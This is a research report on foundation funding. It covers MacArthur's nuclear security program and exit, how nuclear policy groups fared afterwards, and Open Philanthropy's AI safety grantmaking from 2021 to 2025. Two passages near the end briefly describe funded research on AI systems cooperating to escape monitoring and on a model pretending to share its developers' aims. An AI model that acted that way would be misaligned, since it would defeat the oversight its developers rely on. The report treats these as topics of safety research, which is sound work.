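| Year | Highly enriched uranium (tons) | Plutonium (tons) |
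|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,600 ± 300 | 500 ± 25 |
| 2015 | 1,370 ± 125 | 505 ± 10 |
| 2019 | 1,315 ± 130 | 520 ± 15 |

Between 2015 and 2019 the combined total fell by about 40 tons, or 2%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. If the decline was real and continued at that rate, the total would take more than 180 years to reach zero. Most of the decline came from American and Russian disposal of surplus uranium, and ORS found no sign that the grants had affected global totals.

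### MacArthur's reasons for leaving

Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the program in its last years, wrote that after a long review they saw no clear way to reach its goals within its time frame. Kalionzes and Schlater wrote in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* that the foundation decided at the end of 2020 to close the program. It told grantees in February 2021 and published the evaluation the same month.

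MacArthur had always planned to end the program. It was one of four Big Bets, and the foundation later scheduled the other three, on Nigeria, criminal justice and climate change, to close between 2024 and 2026. John Palfrey, the foundation's president, told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation must end programs to change with the times and support a more diverse set of grantees.

These reasons explain why MacArthur ended this program better than they explain why it left the field. Gienapp and colleagues suggested changes to the strategy but did not recommend leaving. They listed remaining opportunities, such as strengthening the Non-Proliferation Treaty, disposing of surplus American material and preparing rules for new types of reactor. The Arms Control Association found it "puzzling" that the foundation had not adjusted its goals and moved its money to the areas where it could see results.

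The people in charge had also changed. Julia Stasch, the president who created the Big Bets, left in 2019. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear program for nearly a decade, became head of another funder, the Ploughshares Fund, in 2020. Michael Krepon wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that MacArthur ended the program because it had grown tired of the field and its new leaders felt they had to choose between arms control and other threats to public safety. Krepon had co-founded the Stimson Center, a think tank that received MacArthur grants, so he was an interested party. But his explanation fits the foundation's decision to reject a revised nuclear program as well as the old one.

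The MacArthur Foundation said the evaluation was only one of several inputs to its review. It also warned that ORS had not assessed the wider nuclear field or grantees' work in general, and that "broader interpretation or application of findings is a misuse of this report". The warning is fair, since ORS tested one strategy against the deadlines set for that strategy. But readers who learn that the largest funder left the field after a critical evaluation will suspect that the field was at fault.

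*Nuclear Challenges*, the MacArthur Foundation's closing account of the program, says that ORS found a "significant impact" on nuclear risk, and credits grantees with incremental decreases in the production and storage of nuclear material around the world. ORS's findings were more cautious. It described some progress in individual countries but did not link the grants to worldwide stocks.

### Was the field, the timing or the goal at fault?

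Some evidence suggests that the field could not make good use of more money. ORS found duplicated work and little coordination. Grantees competed for money from a small number of funders, and some feared that working together would lose them grants. N Square, a network that promotes new approaches to nuclear risk, interviewed more than 70 nuclear professionals in 2019. In *The Greater Than Report*, it named "stasis and risk aversion" as one of four things holding the field back.

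These weaknesses don't show that the field had run out of useful ways to spend money. Grantees finished the work MacArthur paid for, and officials in several governments valued it. Competition for grants is also more likely when money is short. In 2022, Toma still listed how the field would have handled a much larger sum as an open question, because MacArthur had never tried giving one.

Bad timing explains more. MacArthur approved the program as the Nuclear Security Summits were ending, and within a year American voters elected a president who distrusted international agreements. The plan for 2025 also assumed that a president who supported the regime would win in 2020 and that progress would take that president's full term. Joe Biden won, and within weeks the foundation decided to leave. Grantees heard the news in February 2021, the same month the United States and Russia extended New START,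 their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, by five years.

A review at the halfway point can mislead. Suppose a chance to negotiate a global agreement has a 5% probability of appearing in any given year. The probability of at least one chance in the first five years is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, so reviewers would see none in about 77% of cases, even if every grantee had done excellent work. Over ten years the probability of at least one chance rises to about 40%. On these invented numbers, a lack of progress after five years would be weak evidence of poor work by the grantees, but the full program would still have been more likely to fail than to succeed.

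More patience would probably not have saved the original goal. Kalionzes and Schlater write that in 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats, North Korea kept testing missiles, and the Iran deal had no clear way forward. New START expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement, according to Legis1 (2026). The favorable period the plan depended on was very short. These events make it harder to justify persisting with a global agreement, but they strengthen the case for the palliative work, which matters most when relations are worst.

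Other critics blame the standard MacArthur set. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that experts have worked on ending the production of weapons-usable material since the 1960s, and that expecting a breakthrough in five to ten years can be unrealistic. Tierney thinks a fair judgment should include slower progress, such as the drop in the number of nuclear weapons worldwide from over 70,000 to fewer than 15,000 since the Reagan years. But much of that drop came before the Big Bet, and governments made the cuts for many reasons.

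Krepon goes further and argues that each of MacArthur's annual bets on preventing nuclear war succeeded. But no nuclear war happened in those years, so a foundation that had spent nothing could claim the same record. By Krepon's standard, almost any program succeeds until a catastrophe happens, and by MacArthur's, almost any program fails unless governments transform their policies on schedule, so neither standard can separate good grants from bad ones. The Japanese case suggests it would be more useful to ask whether officials adopted a specific proposal and can confirm where it came from.

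MacArthur's design was also part of the problem. ORS found that the grants covered so many topics that, in some areas, it could not see how they contributed to a common result. The program relied on persuading officials, but presidents and ministers make the biggest nuclear decisions, and grantees seldom had direct access to them. MacArthur had decided at the start that building public pressure would be too difficult and costly, but several people told ORS that it would have been a useful complement to the program.

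The foundation had also done little to explain the plan to the people carrying it out. It presented the full theory of change to its leaders in March 2019, more than three years after the board approved the program. Several grantees told ORS they had known little about the strategy or its goal when they received their grants. MacArthur explained the theory of change to them at meetings in autumn 2019, a little over a year before it decided to leave.

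## How did nuclear policy organizations cope when large funders left?

A funder's departure shows whether its grants built anything that can last without them. Until then, a think tank that depends entirely on one foundation looks much like one that other donors would gladly support. The outcome also matters to later funders, because a field that has kept its people can use new money sooner than one that has to train replacements.

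Nuclear policy has lost funders many times. Persbo and Seyle report that the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. The Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations withdrew in the 2000s. Many organizations turned to governments instead, but government funding later shrank too. The best-documented departures are those of the Hewlett Foundation, which made its last nuclear grants in 2014, and the MacArthur Foundation, which scheduled its last payments for the end of 2023.

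### MacArthur's closing grants

Before leaving, the MacArthur Foundation set aside about $30 million for three years of closing grants, which it called the capstone. Its nuclear spending fell from roughly $15 million a year to $10 million, then ended. The amounts and ratings below come from the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). The possible ratings were no progress, some, mixed and good.

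| Part | Purpose | $ million | Grantees | Some recipients | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bring new people and organizations into the field | 5.5 | 13 | Girl Security, Global Zero, Inkstick Media | Mixed |
| Innovate | Challenge the theory that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear war | 4.3 | 5 | Chatham House, Harvard's Managing the Atom project | Some |
| Lead | Limit the security risks of building more nuclear power plants to slow climate change | 3.1 | 5 | Third Way, Good Energy Collective | Some |
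| Preserve | Give flexible support to established "anchor" organizations | 12.8 | 10 | Nuclear Threat Initiative, Stimson Center, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Good |

Most of the differences between MacArthur's published counts of these grants can be explained. *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* announced grants to 28 organizations, and a second announcement in August 2022 added 14 grants. That makes 42, but the foundation gives a final total of 52. The evaluation lists 33 grantees because it covers only the four parts, and it seems to count grants rather than organizations. For example, the Ploughshares Fund received two Cultivate grants, and the figure of 13 is right only if Ploughshares is counted twice.

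Another 11 grants, worth $2.6 million in total, were final payments to organizations from the earlier program, which brings the count to 44. The remaining eight probably include grants to five organizations that the evaluators left out because MacArthur funded them later.

Inside Philanthropy counts 94 organizations that MacArthur's nuclear program funded over its life, including 88 by June 2020. If both counts follow the same rules, the closing grants reached only about six organizations that the program had not already funded.

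MacArthur gave its grantees long notice. It told them in February 2021 that it was leaving, and the *Bulletin* knew its share of the anchor grants by January 2022 (Yue, 2022). According to Kalionzes and Schlater, the foundation made its last grant decisions in June 2022, and the projects could run until mid-2024. Rachel Bronson, then head of the *Bulletin*, told Inside Philanthropy that she was grateful for three years to prepare but that the departure was still "proving disruptive".

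### What survived, according to the evaluators

ORS Impact, which had also evaluated the original program, held 62 interviews with 68 people from December 2022 to July 2024. Grantees gave 32 of the interviews, and outside experts and other funders gave the other 30. Grantees had less reason to flatter MacArthur than before because it was not offering renewals, though some still hoped it would reverse that decision.

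Preserve received the only "good" rating, but its results were fairly modest. All ten anchor organizations had tried to raise money, and nearly half had found some replacement funding, ranging from a small gift to the full amount. Most doubted they could keep working as before. A couple thought their organization or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple were confident about the future.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's grants show how hard it is to identify replacement money. In 2018 the MacArthur Foundation awarded it general support of $1.35 million a year for three years. In 2023 it received $1.3 million from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, another old foundation that has long funded nuclear policy. The Carnegie grant would make up for the lost MacArthur money only if it covered a single year and came on top of Carnegie's usual support.

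Smaller groups had fewer options. The MacArthur Foundation's *Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation* page lists a one-year grant of $300,000 in 2021. The Prospect Hill Foundation's *2023 Grants* lists $55,000 for the center, less than a fifth as much. The center's director still described its operations as very stable and expected to adjust.

The Cultivate grants had less lasting results. Their recipients adopted 33 new diversity policies during the closing program, and some of the people they trained found jobs in the field. But a few grantees said the women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. ORS also found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves.

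The other two parts, on deterrence and nuclear power, had too little time. Two years is short for rigorous research on deterrence, and grantees were still working on theirs when the evaluation ended. Grantees working on nuclear power came to understand the energy industry's concerns better, but the industry and nuclear security experts still distrusted each other.

### Hewlett's earlier exit

Hewlett's Nuclear Security Initiative ran from 2008 to 2014 and made 128 grants totaling $24.7 million, or about $3.5 million a year. More than half of the money went to five organizations, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Ploughshares Fund and Stanford University. Hewlett started the initiative as an exploratory effort and always meant it to be temporary, but did not set an end date at the start. It extended the initiative in 2011.

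ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) drew on 35 interviews and 720 reports by grantees and program officers. Its findings were much more favorable than those on MacArthur's program. Hewlett had paid for advocacy, communications and coordination in a field where most funding had gone to research. Grantees used the resulting campaign network to help win Senate approval of New START in 2010, and then to support talks with Iran. The initiative also helped persuade nuclear power companies to adopt a code of conduct, and strengthened independent expertise in Turkey and Brazil.

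The two verdicts differ partly because ORS asked different questions. It asked where Hewlett's money had made a difference, but it tested MacArthur's program against the goal of a global agreement by 2030. Hewlett had set more than 100 specific policy targets, many of which ORS considered too ambitious for the time and money available. Program officers judged that over 80% of grants had met their targets, but ORS doubted that grantees would readily admit failure to a funder.

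Other foundations found Hewlett's exit abrupt and felt "blindsided" because Hewlett had worked closely with them for years but had not involved them in the decision. ORS asked who would now coordinate the field and whether the work in Turkey and Brazil would continue, but it reported only months after the last grants, when it was too soon to know.

Hewlett, MacArthur and three other funders created the N Square network as a two-year pilot. N Square's *After Eight* (2023) reports that it was still running eight years later, with 122 current and former fellows, because several of those funders kept renewing their support. The network survived Hewlett's departure, but by 2023 it said it was at a crossroads and its funding was constrained. An exit does less damage when other large funders stay, and MacArthur was the largest foundation remaining.

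### Funding after 2021

The yearly totals below come from the Peace and Security Funding Map, as quoted in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*.

| Year | Nuclear philanthropy ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

The total fell by 60% between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur announced that it was leaving. Some of this drop may come from counting multi-year grants entirely in the year they were awarded. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's three-year grant would add $4.05 million to the 2018 total and nothing to 2019 or 2020, although the organization could spend it over all three years. Grantees' income was therefore probably steadier than the totals.

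MacArthur's share is equally uncertain. It averaged about a third from 2014 to 2020, according to Toma, but was nearly 60% in a single year, apparently 2021, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*. Estimates for later years are rougher. In *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (2024), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that MacArthur's departure had cut annual funding from $50 million to $30 million.

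The drop was larger than expected because a planned replacement failed. In June 2022 Toma predicted a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million annually. Longview had hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grants at Carnegie. The money was to come from the Future Fund, a grantmaker that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Todd reports that Longview had only about $500,000 to award for nuclear policy in 2023. Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap, because it had raised its funding bar and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity.

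Nobody appears to have published a full count of the closures and layoffs that followed. Toma reported in 2022 that two advocacy groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were about to merge, but this was before MacArthur's last payments. Most of the well-known organizations survived, but that doesn't show how many of their researchers they kept.

The Ploughshares Fund, which raises money from donors and passes much of it on, offered other groups flexible grants and tried to coordinate the field. It had received money from both Hewlett and MacArthur, so their exits also reduced its own funds. It was still asking for year-end gifts in November 2026 (*Forty-five years of building a safer world*, 2026).

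### New money in 2025 and 2026

Carnegie, which became the Andrew Carnegie Foundation in 2026, led the recovery. In October 2025, nine months after calling for proposals, it awarded seven grants for research on new technologies and nuclear risk (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025)). Three months later, it named 20 more recipients (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026)).

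Eight of the 20 had applied to the $10.2 million consortium that Carnegie formed with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens, a peacebuilding organization. The Global Challenges Foundation joined later. Each member chooses which proposals to support, and several can share the cost of one project. Carnegie's eight awards total about $3 million, so its partners supplied roughly $2.4 million of the consortium's $5.44 million first round.

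Carnegie and its partners awarded almost $14 million in four months, nearly as much as MacArthur used to give in a year. But much of this was not new money, because Carnegie had funded nuclear work since 1983. The consortium's commitment comes to $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur had provided, and lasts only two years.

Most of the new grants are also less flexible than MacArthur's anchor grants were, because they pay for a defined project, often on AI or space. The Arms Control Association, for example, shares $500,000 with two partners to develop safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. Such a grant can keep an expert employed, but it does less to rebuild the organization that supports the expert's work.

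### Can returning money restore lost capacity?

Todd argued that MacArthur's exit would leave people with decades of experience unable to find work. If so, a new funder could hire them quickly and cheaply. But if the brain drain that Toma feared had already happened, the field would no longer have the people to use new money.

The number of applicants supports the optimistic view, because it shows that funders had no shortage of people willing to do the work. In 2019 Carnegie and MacArthur received 83 proposals for 11 grants, according to the MacArthur Foundation. The grants totaled $4.4 million (Ford 2019, *Eleven Grants to Support Nuclear Security*). The consortium received nearly 500 proposals for a first round only slightly larger. Some of the new applicants probably came from AI or space policy, and others may have lost government grants, so the sixfold increase doesn't measure how many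 nuclear experts were idle.

Government cuts also made experienced people available to hire. The State Department laid off about 1,350 employees in July 2025 and planned to downgrade its arms control work, according to *Trump, Laureates Agree* (Liang, Kuramitsu and colleagues, 2025). Only some of these employees can have been nuclear specialists. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) adds that the administration was withdrawing grants from outside researchers, which increased competition for private money.

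New training programs can also start quickly, but a short course for people who already work in the field can't replace a researcher who has left it. In January 2026 Carnegie awarded $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, to teach nuclear policy specialists about AI. The first participants met for five days that July (Mishra, *On the Ground in Silicon Valley*, 2026), and by December the institute was recruiting a second group (Institute for Security and Technology, *Call for Applications*, 2026).

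Experts who lose their jobs don't wait indefinitely for new funding. If 60 people lost their jobs and 30% of those still available left the field for good each year, 42 would remain after one year, 29 after two years and 10 after five. About two years passed between MacArthur's last scheduled payments and the consortium's first awards, so at this hypothetical rate about half of the people would have left by then.

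The losses were probably worst among younger staff. The newest recruits were reportedly the first to go, while senior experts have reputations that help them find a university post or a grant. *Greater Than* recorded that many early- and mid-career staff were unhappy even before MacArthur left, so they might not return if offered their old jobs. A project grant can put a senior expert back to work within months, but a field that lost its recruits in 2023 will be short of experienced 35-year-olds in 2033, however much it spends before then.

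According to the evaluation, newcomers left when money became scarce, while established leaders mostly stayed. This gives reason to doubt the benefit that some people saw in the upheaval when they replied to Todd. One said he would be less excited about funding veterans than "new blood", since the field seemed stuck, and another suggested that "creative destruction" might make room for fresh ideas.

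Organizations may also hesitate to hire when money returns. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes the head of an Illinois nonprofit association as saying that leaders expecting new funds were still afraid to hire because the funds might disappear again. She was speaking about nonprofits in general, but nuclear groups have more reason than most to worry. In Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), Robichaud hoped that people would look back on 2025 as the time the field "was revitalized". The consortium's two-year commitment is enough to restart research, but few people would build a career on two years of funding.

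## How did Open Philanthropy decide how much to spend on AI safety from 2021 to 2025?

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap in nuclear funding, and it paused most new AI safety grants for about seven weeks. It then held applicants to a higher standard. Its giving for technical AI safety (research on making AI systems behave safely, not work on laws and policy) stayed roughly flat in 2023, nearly doubled in 2024 and more than tripled in 2025.

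A shortage of money explains only the start of this sequence. Under the plan Open Philanthropy adopted in January 2023, it could have doubled its spending on AI safety and related work without running out of money for about 20 years. For the next two years it had too few people to find and check grants, and its leaders later said they had hired too slowly.

The table draws on Open Philanthropy's annual reviews and job notices, and on estimates in *New roles on my team* (2023) by Ajeya Cotra, who led the technical grants at the time.

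| Year | Giving to all causes ($ million) | Technical AI safety ($ million) | Who handled technical grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 400 | Less than in 2022 | A team of three, all of whom left that year |
| 2022 | Over 650 | About 25 | No single lead until Cotra took over late in the year |
| 2023 | Over 750 | About 25 by October | Cotra, later with one colleague |
| 2024 | 650 | 46 | Cotra, then Peter Favaloro |
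| 2025 | Over 1,000 | 157 | A team with three grantmakers in November |

### Easy money and a pause

Open Philanthropy recommended more than $400 million in grants in 2021, according to Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. The next year it recommended over $650 million, more than in any earlier year. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* describes a series of open calls that found hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects. The Future Fund was spending FTX money in the same fields. Moskovitz later wrote that capital had "felt ~infinite" and that funders had assumed everything else was unlimited too.

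Open Philanthropy's available assets then fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. The collapse of FTX also left many organizations looking for a new funder. In response, Open Philanthropy paused most new "longtermist" commitments in November. It used this term for grants to AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It still made some urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet any new funding standard. The pause ended around the turn of the year.

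Berger (2024) explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* why losing another funder should raise the bar for grants. Where Open Philanthropy lacks good data, it assumes that the value of funding a field grows with the logarithm of the total, F. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to 1/F, so it doubles when the field's expected funding halves. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks fell by more than half, and the best projects left without funding were now much better than the weakest ones it had been accepting.

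### Ranking 18 months of grants

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, described the new bar in January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders. Team leads ranked their own teams' grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists. A grant was supposed to rank above another if staff would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because a project's first $1 million may do much more good than its next $1 million.

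Staff divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and worked out what it would have cost to fund everything down to each tier. They compared these costs with a guide to yearly spending. The leaders then decided, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund tier 5 grants under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

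About 40% of the dollars in Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months would have reached tier 4 or better, and about 70% would have reached tier 5 or better. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have qualified under the new rules, which is equivalent to funding everything in tier 4 or better and half the money in tier 5.

Karnofsky did not think the other 45% were bad grants. Berger later argued that if a funder's expected funding falls by half and none of its past grants look worse, it had been too cautious. Karnofsky expected total longtermist spending to hold steady or rise despite the higher bar, because so many good projects had lost their funding.

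### How much to spend each year

The yearly guide came from asking how long the available capital should last. Let K be the capital, r the yearly return after inflation, and S the amount spent at the end of each year. Spending S in year t uses up only S/(1+r)^t of today's capital, because the money earns a return in the meantime. If the capital is to run out after T years, these amounts must add up to K:

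K = S/(1+r) + S/(1+r)² + … + S/(1+r)^T = S × [1 − (1+r)^−T] / r

Dividing gives the share of the original capital that the funder can spend each year:

S/K = r / [1 − (1+r)^−T]

With Karnofsky's assumed return of 5%, the formula gives these rates.

| Years until the money runs out | Yearly spending as a share of initial capital |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% |
| 10 | 13.0% |
| 20 | 8.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% |
| Never | 5.0% |

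Karnofsky considered periods of 20 to 50 years and noted that yearly spending varies little within that range. A 5-year period, however, would allow nearly three times as much spending per year as a 20-year period. A funder who expected the most important decisions about AI within a few years would therefore have wanted a much larger budget.

The plan was cautious even if the capital only had to last 20 years. Karnofsky wrote that spending under the new bar could roughly double before reaching a rate that would exhaust the capital in about 20 years. That rate is 8% a year, so the new policy implied spending about 4%. This was less than the assumed return, so the capital set aside for this work would have kept growing. Open Philanthropy had also assumed, conservatively, that longtermist work would receive only 30% to 50% of its money.

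Karnofsky kept initial spending low because he expected giving opportunities to grow faster than capital for a few years, and leaving room at first would avoid raising the bar again later. This made sense if the organization had enough staff to increase spending as soon as the opportunities appeared.

### A budget or a standard of value

Karnofsky acknowledged that, in theory, a funder should make every grant it estimates to be more valuable per dollar than the least valuable grant it would ever otherwise make, however much that adds up to in a year. Open Philanthropy instead chose a sustainable budget and used it to determine how valuable per dollar a grant had to be to get funded.

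The two methods can lead a funder to spend different amounts. Suppose a funder has a budget of $10 million this year and expects the weakest grant it will ever make to produce 3 units of good per dollar. It receives three applications for $5 million each, worth 10, 6 and 4 units per dollar. With a fixed budget, it funds the first two. With a standard of value, it funds all three and spends $15 million, because each is worth more than 3 units per dollar. In a year with few good applications, a funder using the standard would save money that it would have spent under a fixed budget.

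Staff can use the budget method without measuring how much a grant reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can do. Karnofsky had not seen a formal estimate convincing enough to overrule informal judgment. But a budget set mainly by the size of the donors' fortune responds more readily to the stock market than to changes in the field. Open Philanthropy's assets had recovered half of their losses by March 2024. By the formula alone, the amount it could afford to spend had risen by half from its lowest point, even if no project had improved.

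Open Philanthropy kept its higher bar in response. Berger reported that it aimed to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough good grants. Staff estimated that opportunities above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, though growth might be slowing. At that rate, opportunities would double in about 20 months, so the planned increase was modest by comparison.

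### Too few grantmakers

Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold while the number of staff making them only doubled, so each person handled about three and a half times as much money. Berger concluded in 2024 that the organization had hired too slowly to take advantage of all the opportunities that followed the surge of interest in AI.

The technical team had the worst staff shortage. After its three grantmakers left in 2021, Karnofsky handled the larger grants for a while and a colleague handled the smaller ones. Cotra moved from research to grantmaking in late 2022 and spent the first few months almost entirely on requests from groups that had lost FTX money. In October 2023, she estimated that technical giving could "pretty readily double or more" with more people to evaluate grants, do research and run operations.

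The AI policy team had waited to hire for a different reason. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the team, said in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question session, that the strategy had been changing quickly and that hiring people into jobs that might disappear had seemed risky. He called waiting a mistake and wished the team had started growing by 2021 at the latest. By 2023, its members were constantly turning down opportunities because they had no time.

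Open Philanthropy (2023) told job seekers that it was probably allocating tens of millions of dollars suboptimally in ways that more hours of work could reveal. In its example, if an investigator correctly finds that a $200,000 grant would achieve almost nothing and the funder drops it, the effect is the same as giving the funder another $200,000. A shortage of grantmakers can therefore lead to bad grants as well as slow ones.

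Technical grantmakers were hard to recruit because many people with the right knowledge preferred to do research themselves. Pay may also have made recruiting harder. Open Philanthropy based salaries on a survey of large foundations and aimed for the 75th percentile. A participant in the question session pointed out that technical safety researchers at nonprofits earned up to about $400,000. Open Philanthropy agreed that its candidates could realistically take those jobs instead, raised the advertised pay moderately and planned a separate pay scale.

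Open Philanthropy then searched unsuccessfully for a senior outsider with technical experience, and Peter Favaloro took over the grants in late 2024. Berger also admitted in March 2025 that for years no one had been clearly responsible for work on protecting AI models from theft, although Open Philanthropy had recognized its importance early.

When Ozzie Gooen, a researcher, complained of "surprisingly little funding" for technical safety, Favaloro agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held spending back. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent grants were ready to fund. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy was also slow to notice that better AI models were making new kinds of experiment possible, so its disappointment with earlier technical grants held back spending for too long.

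Even the increase in 2024 was concentrated in one area. Roughly half of that year's technical spending, about $25 million, went to benchmarks for AI agents, which test what AI systems can do when they act with some independence. All other technical work received about as much as the whole program did in 2022.

### The work Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, announced that it was leaving a handful of areas, so some applicants lost access to its funding. These areas made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one program. It said that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that the choice did not reflect the value of the work. Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision.

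Good Ventures also declined to enter some new areas, including the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, which interested Open Philanthropy's staff. In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a forum post that drew a long public argument, Berger explained that Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. An inexpensive and promising project could therefore be turned down because the donors would have to spend time understanding or defending it.

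The most persistent critic was Oliver Habryka, head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. He thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism for not wanting to fund work that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value or that might hurt their reputations. In his view, the policy excluded particular methods, communities and conclusions instead of narrowing the list of problems to solve. He argued that AI risk is too poorly understood for a funder to rule out lines of research in advance, and that unusual work had attracted other donors to the field, including Tallinn.

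Moskovitz replied that energy, attention, stress and political influence limited him more than money did. He felt responsible for what his money supported but could not know every grantee, and he had disagreed with the results too often to trust others by default. "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either," he wrote. He accepted that the decision left good projects unfunded and hoped other donors would fund them, since he also thought it unhealthy for one donor to dominate these fields.

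Habryka had a stake in the matter, because the new policy ruled out grants to Lightcone. But the exchange showed a weakness in the 2023 method: staff had ranked grants by how much good they would do per dollar, while the donor was also considering drawbacks that the ranking left out. The withdrawals were too small to explain slow technical spending in 2024, but they mattered more to the groups affected. According to the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, the research group Rethink Priorities probably lost significant funding for work on digital minds and had replaced only some of it, without long-term commitments.

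Good Ventures partly reversed its position in October 2025. It became open to funding research on digital minds and to considering a wider range of work on AI policy from the political right.

### The 2025 request for proposals

Favaloro's new team began with a public call for research, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough. It described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding.

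The areas fell into five groups. One covered attempts to break the safety measures on AI systems, including tests of whether monitoring would still work if several systems cooperated to escape it. The other four covered deceptive behavior, ways of examining a model's internal workings, theories that could predict how models will behave, and more speculative ideas. The team marked eight areas as favorites and set a high bar for three, including entirely new approaches to controlling systems far more capable than people. It acknowledged that the list was weighted toward subjects its own evaluators knew.

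Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect an answer within about two weeks. Those with strong ideas then submitted a plan and a budget. For a small grant, these and a short video call were usually enough. The team aimed to decide within roughly two months of the application, and to make grants of between $50,000 and $5 million. Researchers could apply for money to cover computing costs alone, to run a project of six months to two years, or to start a laboratory. New organizations faced a higher standard and more checks. Applications closed on April 15, 2025.

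Open Philanthropy also changed how it approved grants under the call so the team could move faster. Berger credited the call with helping to raise technical giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The team made more than 200 grants, so the average was under $800,000. Some of this money may not have come through the call, because the team also supported existing research organizations and started new ones.

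Coefficient Giving's combined commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025. Growth in the technical program's grants accounts for $111 million of that rise, or about 61%, if the combined total includes all of those grants.

The team did this with only three grantmakers, according to Coefficient Giving's job notice *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). If the team stayed that size and nobody else helped, each grantmaker handled an average of about $52 million and at least 67 grants in a year. Coefficient Giving said that the team had to sort proposals aggressively and could not investigate all the promising ones.

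### Why did technical giving triple?

Better opportunities must account for part of the rise. Berger wrote that by early 2025 a shortage of funding and talent had replaced a lack of useful approaches as the main obstacle to progress. More capable models let researchers produce and study problems they could previously only discuss in theory, such as a system pretending to share its developers' aims. If technical grants had grown by 50% a year from $25 million in 2022, in line with the estimate for catastrophic risks as a whole, they would have reached about $84 million in 2025. The actual total was nearly twice that. However, Cotra was already short of time in 2022 and 2023, so $25 million probably understates the good opportunities that existed then.

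The timing fits well with the explanation that Open Philanthropy spent more because it could process grants faster. Cotra predicted in 2023 that more staff would quickly lead to more grants, and spending tripled in the first full year after Open Philanthropy built a new team. Favaloro had difficulty finding excellent projects, and a larger staff can't approve proposals that don't exist, but the 2025 call probably led researchers to propose some of the projects that the earlier search had failed to find. Researchers have little reason to write a detailed proposal before they know a funder wants it, and in the call Open Philanthropy listed the work it would fund and asked for only 300 words at first. The new team and the better models arrived at almost the same time, so it is impossible to say precisely how much each contributed.

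Open Philanthropy may also have accepted weaker projects. If a program's budget determines its bar for funding, more than tripling the budget lowers the bar unless good opportunities grow just as fast. Berger wrote in March 2025 that whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster was still an open question, and that the answer depended partly on how much money good projects could quickly absorb. He did not mention a lower bar for AI safety in his letter about 2025. The team ended that year with many proposals it had not investigated, which suggests it wasn't short of applicants, though some of those proposals may have been weak.

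Outsiders can't settle the question, because Open Philanthropy defined the bar by comparison with particular past grants and did not publish the ranking. Readers of Karnofsky's announcement asked for the full list. One, who helped start new charities, said not knowing the standard made people hesitate to found organizations that would depend on Open Philanthropy. The heads of several grantees, including Habryka, offered to let it publish their organizations' tiers. Others objected that readers would treat the tiers as a ranking of organizations, and that contacting perhaps 100 to 120 grantees would take a lot of senior staff time.

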